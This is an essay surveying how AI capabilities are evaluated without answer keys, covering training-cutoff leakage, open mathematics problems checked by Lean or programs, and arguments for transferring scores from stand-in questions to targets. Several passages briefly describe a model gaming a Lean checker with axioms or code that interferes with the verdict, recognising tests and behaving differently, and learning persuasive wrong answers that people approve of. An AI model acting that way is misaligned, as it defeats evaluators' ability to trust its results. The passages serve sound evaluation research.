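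AI-written solutions can also leak, because a company whose model has solved a problem may use that work to train its next model, whatever the official cutoff. Yao and colleagues therefore excluded from their "unexposed" counts every problem for which the same developer's models had supplied the key mathematics. Together with the date rule, this exclusion left only 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of those 15 and 3 of the other 25, so there is no sign that exposure raised its score.

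### Cutoffs that nobody knows exactly

A model's cutoff is often uncertain. Li and colleagues list December 2025 as the developer's stated cutoff for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, before anyone had solved any of the 40 problems. Yao and colleagues used the model's release date, 10 September 2026, as a safe upper limit. All 40 problems are new to the model if the December date is used, but only 5 are if the September date is used.

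Models also have different cutoffs, so using a single date for all of them can let in findings that some models saw in training. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore applies the filter separately to each pair of model and question, and warns that unfiltered scores can greatly overstate the ability of models with recent cutoffs. It gives August 2025 as the cutoff of GPT-5.4. SciPredict uses a single date, 31 March 2025, for all its models, including the slightly older GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2's cutoff was near August, its training data could have included some of the papers. Any set of this kind also goes out of date. Developers state cutoffs between March and June 2026 for several newer models, so SciPredict is now safe to use only with older ones.

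Testers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A drop suggests that the model memorized some of the earlier answers. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that whether scores drop depends on how the questions are written. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. On abstracts from an older collection, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

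A model whose score doesn't drop on papers published after its cutoff may still have seen the earlier papers. The rewritten questions may have given it little chance to use what it remembered, in which case the leak didn't inflate its score. Testing on later papers removes the model's exposure to the answers, but those papers may also be harder or easier than the earlier ones. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested models on predicting which papers would win awards. One model's score fell by 17.7 points after its cutoff, while several others' scores rose by more than ten.

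### Findings that are easy to guess

Anyone familiar with a field would expect many of its new findings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Yet where a study had found an effect, the model correctly predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time.

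For example, one of SciPredict's physics questions asks for a ratio that the STAR experiment measured in collisions of gold nuclei, and accepts any answer from 0.25 to 0.40. A human expert answered 0.4, citing the result of an earlier run of the same experiment, and rated the question very feasible. The paper the question was drawn from was an overview of the experiment's recent highlights, so the new result may also have been public before that paper.

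To measure how much guessing contributes, Li and colleagues ran each of their 25 tasks twice, once letting the agent download and analyse public data and once making it answer from what it already knew. Eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without data and between 56% and 95% with it. If the tasks are meant to test new analysis of data, the gain between the two runs is more informative than the final score.

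They had also used GPT-6 Sol to screen out findings it could predict, but the remaining tasks were still partly guessable. This screening removes unsurprising results, which are common in ordinary research. If the goal is to predict everyday experiments, a test without such results will underrate a model that is good at predicting the usual outcome.

### Clear results get published

Journals prefer studies that find a clear effect, and researchers often don't publish the others. Suppose 90% of published studies of some type of treatment report an effect, but only half of all studies run do. A model that always predicts an effect will be right 90% of the time on published studies, even those published after its training data ends, but only 50% of the time on new experiments.

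BrainBench avoids the simplest form of the problem because its altered abstracts usually report an effect as clear as the real one, with the direction reversed or two brain regions swapped. A habit of expecting effects therefore doesn't help the solver choose. Li and colleagues' runs without data also check for this habit, since a model that relies on it will do about as well without the data as with it. Neither method adds the studies that were never published. SciPredict's reviewers may have widened the gap by removing questions with ambiguous wording or unclear answers, because experiments with messy results are probably more likely to produce such questions. A tester could get closer to the targets by using studies that journals agreed to publish before anyone knew the results.

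## Open problems whose solutions a computer can check

A tester can use problems that nobody has solved, provided a computer can check any proposed solution. No model can have read the answer to such a problem until somebody solves it. Unpublished proofs and recent findings only work as test questions for a while, because their answers soon become public.

### Hard to find, quick to check

In a Latin square, every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. For example, one 3-by-3 Latin square has the rows 012, 120, 201, and another has the rows 012, 201, 120. If you lay one over the other, the nine cells contain nine different pairs of digits, which makes the squares *orthogonal*. Mathematicians have long wondered whether there are three 10-by-10 Latin squares that are all orthogonal to each other.

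A computer can check three proposed squares almost instantly by going through 30 rows, 30 columns and the 100 pairs in each of the three overlays. Finding the squares is much harder, since there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in a single 10-by-10 grid with ten symbols. This difference in difficulty is called a generator-verifier gap. A tester who plants solutions can rely on such a gap only if one-way functions exist, but with an open problem the tester doesn't have to produce an answer.

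As with random 3-SAT puzzles, checking a set of grids can show that the three squares exist, but can't show that they don't.

### Two collections with checking programs

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection that has grown from 101 problems to 113. Most require an exact formula for a number that people can only approximate. Others require an object that beats the best published one, or an object that nobody has found, such as the three Latin squares.

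One problem concerns an integral with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and a derivation confirms it. But the checking program requires a match to only 20 digits and no derivation, so Wang and colleagues describe the formulas it accepts as strong conjectures.

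A solver could also match the digits without finding a formula, by submitting code that calculates the integral numerically. Wang and colleagues forbid this and use a language model to detect it. That model rejected 50 answers from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol even though they matched the digits, and only ten of that version's answers counted as solutions. The scores therefore depend heavily on a language model that can make mistakes, although the collection was designed to be marked by computation.

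Ten of the 113 problems have known solutions and serve as a calibration set. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved seven of those ten but only six of the other 103. A tester who used the ten to estimate the model's success rate on the rest would have overestimated it by a factor of 12. The model may have read some of the known solutions, and some of the unsolved problems may have no solution.

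FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 problems, each with its own checking program. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board reviewed them. In the lowest of four tiers, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

Some of these checking programs also accept evidence short of proof. For example, experts believe nobody can factor certain large numbers within a set time without a general breakthrough. A program can easily confirm that an AI system has factored a few of them, but this doesn't prove that the system's method always works.

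The checking programs can be faulty too. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*. One was to find a surface with many singular points, and the other was to find a way to identify knots that come undone when the string passes through itself once. Epoch AI tests its programs on solved variants of the problems, so its trust in the programs also depends on how well solved problems match unsolved ones.

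Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems in the collection have no solution that the programs could accept. Even a perfect solver might therefore solve only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems. In September, the group dropped another problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this collection, and it retires each problem once somebody solves it. In August, three people working with Claude reported finding a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check the grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI has also dropped problems for being too minor, including one with an AI-generated solution. That may have been justified, but if testers tend to notice that a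 problem is minor only after an AI system has solved it, the collection will understate what AI can do.

### Checking proofs instead of objects

Most open problems aren't stated as a search for an object. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A computer can find the three fractions for billions of values of n, but it can't try every n. A program could confirm a counterexample, but if the conjecture is true, only a general proof can settle it.

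Lean makes such problems usable as tests. The solver writes a proof in Lean's programming language, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. The tester can accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair problem. The exceptions are the rare conjectures that can't be proved or disproved from the axioms.

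A model could pass the check without proving the conjecture by adding it as an axiom, changing a definition so that it becomes trivial, or including code that interferes with the verdict. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator takes only the text of the proof, compiles it in isolation, checks that it proves exactly the tester's statement, and rechecks every step with the kernel.

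Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, its natural numbers include no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean without allowing for this, the result may be trivially true or false. Somebody still has to read each statement carefully, but that takes much less work than reading every proof.

### The same models on two sets of open conjectures

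Two collections from 2026 use Lean in this way. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences that anyone can submit to. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already translated the conjectures into Lean. The other collection, published in September, contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, up to a spending limit.

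| Conjectures | Limit per conjecture | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, all 492 | $50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| OEIS Open, random 100 | $200 | Claude Fable 5 | 44% |
| OEIS Open, random 100 | $200 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% |
| Erdős, 68 | $300 | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 3% |
| Erdős, 68 | $300 | Claude Fable 5 | 0% |
| Erdős, 68 | $300 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 0% on the Erdős conjectures.

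The larger budget explains only part of the rise from 30% to 44% on OEIS Open, because the model changed too. Adamczewski found that success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so a fourfold increase would explain only about six of the 14 points. Chance may account for some of the rest, since a score on 100 conjectures has a standard error of about five points.

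Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of 100 open conjectures in one collection and, with a larger budget, none of 68 in the other. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The test programs differed slightly, but Adamczewski had tried the more elaborate one on OEIS Open and found it made no difference.

The way people chose the conjectures is a much better explanation. For OEIS Open, the Google DeepMind researchers had a model pick 500 from a list of 2,649, and told it to avoid famous problems and choose good candidates for automated proof. One prolific mathematician had proposed 37% of the final set. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references, so probably few people had worked on them. Some of the Lean statements may also be faulty, which would tend to make them easier.

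Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems because they seemed especially hard and interesting. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

An "open" problem is one with no known solution. Experts may have worked on it for decades, nobody may have tried it, or someone may already have solved it. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had been solved years earlier. The label is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is, and a tester can't substitute one set of open problems for another just because both are open.

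Expert judgements of difficulty are helpful but also imperfect. In additional attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved one of these in all six attempts, one of which cost only $47. All 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed.

One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two selections add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra disproved this. It also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known problem about networks from 1962, with an argument that *FrontierMath Erdős* calls surprisingly short and elegant. The model found this argument in one of three attempts, after mathematicians had failed to find it for over 60 years.

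The scores also go out of date quickly. The current page for *FrontierMath Erdős* lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, including the five that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's tests. OpenAI's October release of several hundred papers solved many of the 17. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture gives a different one of these. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a paper from the October release showing that five colours are not enough, which would disprove the conjecture that the answer is 5 and leave the other two open.

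### Successes without a denominator

The Erdős collection is partly a response to complaints about how companies announce mathematical results. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, objects that companies announce successes but not failures. He says they also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how close the solution was to existing literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

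In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems and reported the cost of finding them. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A problem listed as open may also already have a published solution. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had in fact found published solutions that Bloom's website did not yet list.

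A single result, however impressive, is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. To estimate a success rate, a tester would also need to know which other problems the models had tried.

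In its October release, OpenAI said that it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it published papers on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems tried, a rate that readers could not have calculated without knowing the total.

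The release also addresses some of the other complaints. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. One of the most important results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing.

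The 9% is an average over one collection of problems, and the two Lean collections show how much the choice of problems affects the result. To apply the 9% to other open problems, a tester would need to know which of the 4,000 problems the model solved and which it failed on.

### What checkable problems leave out

The main objection to all these tests is that a computer can check only some kinds of mathematics. Most open problems can't be solved by producing an object for a computer to check, and mathematicians can't yet state many of them in Lean without first building long chains of definitions. A model might be much better at the checkable kinds than at the rest.

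Epoch AI largely accepts this objection for the problems that have checking programs. It says these problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory and leave out very many important questions, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at this sort of problem. But the programs let it test new models without asking mathematicians to read every proof. It chose not to use Lean for this collection partly so that it could include problems that are hard to state in Lean and test mathematical skill separately from skill at writing formal proofs.

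The second reason is serious because a model could find a correct argument and still score zero if it ran out of money while writing out the background. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, which grew to 1.2 million lines when others translated it into Lean. Most of that work went into a known theorem that Lean's standard library lacked.

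*FrontierMath Erdős* replies that formal proofs still cover far more of mathematics than checkable objects do, because a problem only has to be expressible in Lean. The October release supports this, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 of its 372 results as counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. A test that accepted only checkable objects would probably have missed most of these results.

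Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model also had successes in work it had not formalised. This is some evidence against the idea that AI can do only checkable mathematics. But it doesn't show that the model is equally good at both kinds, because that depends on how many problems of each kind it tried. The results without a Lean proof are also the most likely to contain errors.

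Wang and colleagues plan to add Lean problems to HorizonMath. Epoch AI expects progress on Erdős's problems to correlate at least somewhat with progress in mathematics generally, though it says the inference isn't airtight. These replies are reasonable, but they reduce the gap between checkable and uncheckable problems without measuring it. First Proof avoids much of the selection for checkable problems by having experts read ordinary proofs, but it needed 30 referees to grade ten problems.

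The Lean tests also don't show how likely a model's answer is to be wrong when nobody can check it. They show how often a model can find a proof that passes. The model can run Lean while it works, so it can see when a proof fails and keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of money. In the main Erdős test, none of the failed attempts produced a verified proof, so they misled nobody. On a problem with no checker, the same model might stop at a wrong proof and present it as finished.

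Suppose a model solves 3% of a set of problems with Lean's help. If it attempts 100 similar problems without Lean, we might expect about three correct answers. But it could also give anywhere from zero to 97 wrong ones, depending on how well it recognises its own failures. To measure this, a tester could withhold Lean, ask the model for a written proof or an admission of failure, and then try to formalise the proofs it submits. Some correct proofs would probably be too laborious to formalise, so experts would still have to read those.

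## How the eight cases argue for a match

In all eight cases, testers had some reason to expect similar success rates on the targets and the stand-ins. The reasons vary widely, as does how much testing supports them.

| Case | Who knows the answers | What was matched | What was not | Was the match tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | The analyst, from measurements | Field, quantity and form of question | Extreme values, later periods | Rarely. In one real-estate panel, good calibration carried over |
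| Planted puzzles | The tester, who chose the solution first | Size and density; with quiet planting, all typical properties | Number of solutions | Yes. It held for colouring puzzles, but balanced 3-SAT puzzles failed against a fourth kind of solver |
| Integrals | The program that wrote the answer first | Type of problem, functions used | Lengths of problem and answer | Yes, and it failed (99.7% against 27.5%) |
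| Quantum circuits | The tester, by simulating a reduced circuit | Qubits, cycles and over 90% of the gates | Some links between the two halves | Yes, and it held within a wide margin (0.224% against 0.191%) |
| Expert exams | The question's writer | Gap in knowledge between supervisor and model | Whether anyone knows the answer | Partly. Answers that a checker passed were right 31% of the time on an exam and 11% on reviewed unsolved questions |
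| Unpublished proofs | The mathematician who found the proof | Origin in current research | Length of proof, certainty that a solution exists | No |
| Findings after a cutoff | Anyone who has read them, but not the model | Field, absence from the training data | How easy the findings were to reach | Barely. All eight problems that agents solved came from the solved set, which could be chance |
| Open problems with checkers | Nobody | Unsolved status | Earlier effort by experts, kind of mathematics | Only between two checkable collections (44% against 0%) |

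The clearest tests come from cases where somebody could check the targets after all, so these tests are weaker evidence about targets that nobody will ever check. For the targets nobody will check, testers have to argue indirectly that the checkable tasks are as hard. They can use six kinds of argument, and most of the eight cases rely on more than one.

### Common origin

The simplest argument is that the same process produced the stand-ins and the targets. The argument works only if whatever made some of the questions checkable had nothing to do with the source's chance of being right. If both premises are true, the two sets are exchangeable.

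A tester can guarantee the premise about selection by choosing at random which answers to check. If a specialist has time to check only 50 of 1,000 answers, the score on a random 50 is a fair estimate of the score on the other 950. This works only if the specialist could have checked any of the 1,000.

Without a lottery, checkable questions are often easier than the rest, as newly solved mathematics problems probably are.

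Defenders can reply that the selection often works through something visible, such as proof length, and that the tester can reweight the score to correct for it. They can also consider each step of the selection separately. First Proof required problems that had been solved but whose solutions were unpublished. Whether a recent solution has been published yet probably has little to do with difficulty, so a score on unpublished problems should carry over fairly well to other newly solved ones. Extending the score to unsolved problems is much harder to justify.

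### Indistinguishability

The argument is that if nobody can tell the stand-ins from the targets, the source must do about equally well on both. If it did much better on the stand-ins, its success on a question would be a clue to which set the question came from.

We can measure how different the two sets are by treating each as a probability distribution over possible questions. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). For example, if 30% of stand-ins and 45% of targets have more than 50 words, the distance is at least 0.15.

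Write P(A) for the probability that a random stand-in has some property A, and Q(A) for the probability that a random target has it. Then

distance = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all properties A

One such property is that the source answers the question correctly. Call this property R. The source's success rate is P(R) on the stand-ins and Q(R) on the targets, and the difference for one property can't exceed the largest difference for any property. Therefore

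|P(R) − Q(R)| ≤ distance

Nobody has to know which targets have property R. Each target only has to have a right answer.

The bound also holds if the source gives different answers on different attempts. Let s(x) be its chance of being right on question x. The difference between the success rates is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x)) × s(x) over all questions. This sum is largest if s(x) is 1 wherever P(x) is greater than Q(x) and 0 everywhere else, when it equals the distance.

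Suppose the source gets 90% of the stand-ins right and the distance is 0.2. Its success rate on the targets is then between 70% and 100%, since the calculated upper limit of 110% exceeds the maximum possible. Both extremes are possible if 80% of each set is the same mixture of questions and the other 20% of the targets are of a kind that never appears among the stand-ins. If the source fails on all the new questions and its errors on the stand-ins are all in the shared part, it gets 70 of every 100 targets right. If it gets all the new questions right and makes no errors in the shared part, it gets all 100 right.

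*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the same bound for error rates and credits it to earlier work by Ben-David and others. It calls the bound over-pessimistic because the bound allows for every pattern of errors, including the worst, whereas a real solver's errors usually don't fall in the worst pattern.

### Why a failed classifier proves little

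To use the bound, the tester needs an upper limit on the distance. A natural approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two sets apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the steps. The tester labels equal numbers of questions from both sets, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest.

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show how accuracy relates to distance. With equal numbers from both sets,

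distance = 1 − 2 × (lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve)

A real classifier's error rate can't be lower than the lowest possible rate, so putting the real rate into the formula gives a lower limit on the distance. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has an error rate of 0.4, so the distance is at least 0.2. When the sets differ in size, the tester can instead add the classifier's accuracies on the two sets and subtract 1, a version given in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020). If the classifier recognises 70% of stand-ins and 60% of targets, the distance is at least 0.3.

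But the tester needs an upper limit on the distance. A classifier that does no better than guessing shows only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of any two sets. According to Tao and colleagues' formulas, the estimate falls short of the true distance by twice the classifier's excess error, and the tester doesn't know how large that error is.

The shortfall can be as large as possible. Suppose every question has 20 yes-or-no features that look like coin tosses, but the number of yeses is always even in a stand-in and odd in a target. Any 19 of the features are equally random in both sets, so a classifier that leaves out even one feature will be right half the time. Yet the two sets share no questions, so the distance between them is 1, and a source could get every stand-in right and every target wrong. Planted XOR puzzles, which many tests cannot distinguish from random ones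 but Gaussian elimination can, come close to this example.

Collecting more questions usually won't help enough. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a proof that checking whether n-bit strings are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. For 100 bits, that is about a quadrillion samples.

They propose a more modest measure, the largest difference over a limited class of properties. For a class of simple rules, such as small decision trees, a manageable number of questions can be enough. The earlier derivation then works only if "the source answers this question correctly" is in the class the tester checked. A tester who has matched length, subject and format can rule out differences that come from simple combinations of these, but not differences that depend on something else.

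### What fast programs can check

Cryptographers use a much broader class, which contains every property that a fast program can compute. Two sets are *computationally indistinguishable* if no fast program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. For checkable questions, this condition is strong enough to justify almost any match.

The reasoning is the same as for planted puzzles. If a fast source did noticeably better on the stand-ins, combining it with a fast answer checker would produce a fast program that distinguishes the sets. No such program exists, so the source's success rates on the sets must be almost equal.

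If nobody can check the targets quickly, the combined program doesn't exist and the argument fails. For example, suppose each question is an encrypted bit that the source has to decrypt. All the stand-ins are encryptions of 0 and all the targets are encryptions of 1. If the encryption is secure, no fast program can tell the two sets apart, but a source that always answers "0" gets 100% on the stand-ins and 0% on the targets.

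A tester could avoid this by planting stand-ins with each possible answer. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) uses such a test in a proof about encryption. A verifier wants an untrusted prover to decrypt a batch of messages that each hide a 0 or a 1. The verifier adds its own messages, half hiding 0 and half hiding 1, shuffles everything, and rejects the batch if the prover gets any of the added ones wrong. Among messages that hide the same bit, the prover can't tell which ones the verifier added. A prover that got a random 5% of each kind wrong would pass a test with 100 added messages only 0.6% of the time.

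This is a strong argument for a match, because the stand-ins resemble the targets even when we hold the right answer fixed. A tester can easily arrange this when there are only two possible answers. A tester whose targets are research questions usually can't list the possible answers, let alone plant questions for each one. The best reply is that a source's success on such questions probably depends more on ordinary features, such as the subject and the amount of reasoning, than on a hidden pattern like an odd number of yeses. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about the source instead of a proof.

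### Shared mechanism

A tester who knows why the source fails doesn't need the two sets to look alike. This argument assumes that the tester has found the causes of failure on the stand-ins, that the same causes act on the targets with a known strength, and that nothing else causes failures on the targets.

Google's estimate for its largest quantum circuit relied partly on this argument, because it used a formula based on component error rates. Such a formula can also correct for known differences. If a target has 50 more two-qubit gates than the stand-in and each fails 0.5% of the time, the target's fidelity should be about 22% lower. From resemblance alone, the tester could only conclude that the fidelities should be similar.

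The premise that nothing else causes failures is the easiest to challenge, because a new cause may appear only on the targets. For example, a tester who had studied only random circuits would have overestimated how well several processors ran structured circuits.

One reply is to approach the targets in steps, as Google did when it tested patch circuits and then elided ones. This would probably reveal a cause that grows gradually, but it might miss one that appears suddenly.

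Testers have no comparable formula for language models. They can still vary a suspected cause and see whether the scores change, as when an AI agent tried office tasks with and without a file of private conventions. But to do this for a target, they would have to know what the agent lacks for that target. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying models' internal workings and the theory of learning to understand how skill carries over between tasks.

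### Equal measured difficulty

Testers can also measure the targets' difficulty without marking them, and choose stand-ins with the same measured difficulty. The score on the stand-ins applies to the targets only if the measure predicts this particular source's failures, and does so equally well for both sets.

The best measures, such as other models' success rates, usually need an answer key. Human ratings are available for targets, but they have a mixed record. They were a useful guide to models' accuracy on SciPredict and a poor one on First Proof.

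Disagreement between models is another measure that needs no answer key. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses one model to look for signs of error in another's answers. On MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, a second model of the same size but from a different family was as useful as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, where the model must recall a fact without options, a stronger second model helped.

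Agreement can be misleading, though, because models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Two models might agree on 80% of the stand-ins and 80% of the targets. If popular misconceptions are more common among the targets, the agreed answers will be wrong more often there, and the tester won't see any difference.

Even an unbiased measure can produce a bad match if it is noisy. Suppose the targets have an average difficulty of 2 on the Rasch scale, the pool of possible stand-ins has an average of 0, and half of the variation in the pool's measured difficulty is noise. If the tester picks stand-ins that measured 2, some will be easier questions that happened to measure high, so the average true difficulty of the stand-ins will be only about 1. A source with an ability of 2 would then have a 50% chance of answering correctly on a target of average difficulty, but a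 73% chance on a stand-in of average difficulty.

The tester can answer this objection well if they know how noisy the measure is. In the example, questions that measured 4 would have a true average of 2, so the tester should use those. There may be few of them, and the correction doesn't fix a measure that is wrong for this source.

### Rehearsal

If nobody can measure how well skill carries over to the targets, a tester can measure how well it carries over a similar gap where people can mark both sides. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives an example with physics problems at three levels of difficulty. People can mark levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, so they train an AI system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a system trained on the problems people can mark would also do well on level 3.

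The argument assumes that the marks show how well skill carried over from level 1 to level 2, and that the step to level 3 resembles that earlier step. The score can change from one level to the next. If it reliably falls by ten points at each step people can measure, the tester can allow for another ten-point fall. A source that can recognise tests may behave differently on them.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran many rehearsals, which they compared to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel to predict how the parts will perform in the air. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. In each rehearsal, they trained a model on one set of instructions and tested it on another, with the right choices known for both. The 69 pairs of sets included easy and hard versions of the same task, different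 subjects, and cases designed to reveal what the model had learned.

Many of the results looked encouraging. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge Python programs chose the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on easy visual puzzles, it also did well on much harder ones.

The results were different on the specially designed cases. In one set, the instruction mentioned a reward for disobeying it, such as $100 for answering in capital letters after being told not to. The trained model often preferred the disobedient response. Across all the test sets, it chose the right response 66% of the time on average, but it agreed 70% of the time with a rule that picks the response to which the original model assigns the higher probability. Since good responses are often the more probable ones, the trained model could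 do well on many tests without learning to judge whether a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues could not establish exactly why the model's choices were so similar to the rule's.

Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 of the hardest pairs as a standard test and tried several training methods. The best method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15. On average, it beat the simple rule by 12 percentage points out of a possible 48 or so, while standard fine-tuning beat the rule by 4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard fine-tuning, because they had chosen pairs on which it did badly.

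They also tested whether small models' results could predict those of larger ones. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.74 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.95. This suggests that a tester can learn a lot from a slightly smaller model, but the largest model was only ten times the size of the smallest, so the result is weak evidence about larger differences in size.

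### Newer tests of easy-to-hard transfer

Newer studies have measured the steps in difficulty more carefully. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six sets into ten levels by how hard they were for thousands of models. They then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models usually improved most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened. At wide gaps, they sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest level helped at nearby levels, but performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range.

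Some earlier studies found that training on easy questions was almost as good as training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues think those studies overestimated the effect because they used human ratings and only two or three difficulty levels. A set that people consider hard may contain many questions that models find easy, which makes the difficulty gap between the easy and hard sets look wider than it is.

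The training method seems to matter as well. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 small graph problems, with at most 14 nodes and links combined, and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. Since Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, their results may understate what other methods can do. In the graph study, transferring skill to a different representation was also harder than transferring it to larger problems in the same representation. A tester who rehearses only with increases in size could therefore be too optimistic about targets that are also represented differently.

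The main objection to rehearsal is that the last gap may differ in kind from the earlier ones. People can judge the answers at levels 1 and 2, so a system may pass both by learning to produce answers that people approve of. At level 3, where people can't tell right answers from persuasive wrong ones, a system that had learned this would make errors that nobody notices. Good results at the first two levels would not reveal the problem.

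A tester can also simulate part of this change with sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a system and experts then grade its work. A system that only learned to please the non-experts should get a low grade from the experts. Simulating many different kinds of gap between non-experts and experts also makes it less likely that one accidental similarity explains every success. But experts must still be able to grade the work in each simulation, and Clymer and colleagues warn that methods that work on tasks humans can judge may not work on tasks they can't.

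### Later audit

Sometimes the answers to target questions become available later. If the tester has recorded what the source said beforehand, the tester can then use the targets to check whether the match held. To apply this result to other targets, the tester must also assume that the targets that could be checked resemble the rest.

The real-estate panel and the later simulation of Google's largest circuit give more direct evidence of a match than any resemblance between questions does, but there is only one panel and one circuit.

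Auditing some targets can leave a lot of uncertainty about the others. If 30 of 100 target answers eventually become checkable and 27 of them are right, the total number of right answers could still be anywhere from 27 to 97. Narrowing this range requires a separate reason to think the 30 are typical, and they probably aren't if easier questions get settled sooner.

Audits can also come too late. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Errors in an AI safety assessment need to be corrected sooner than that.

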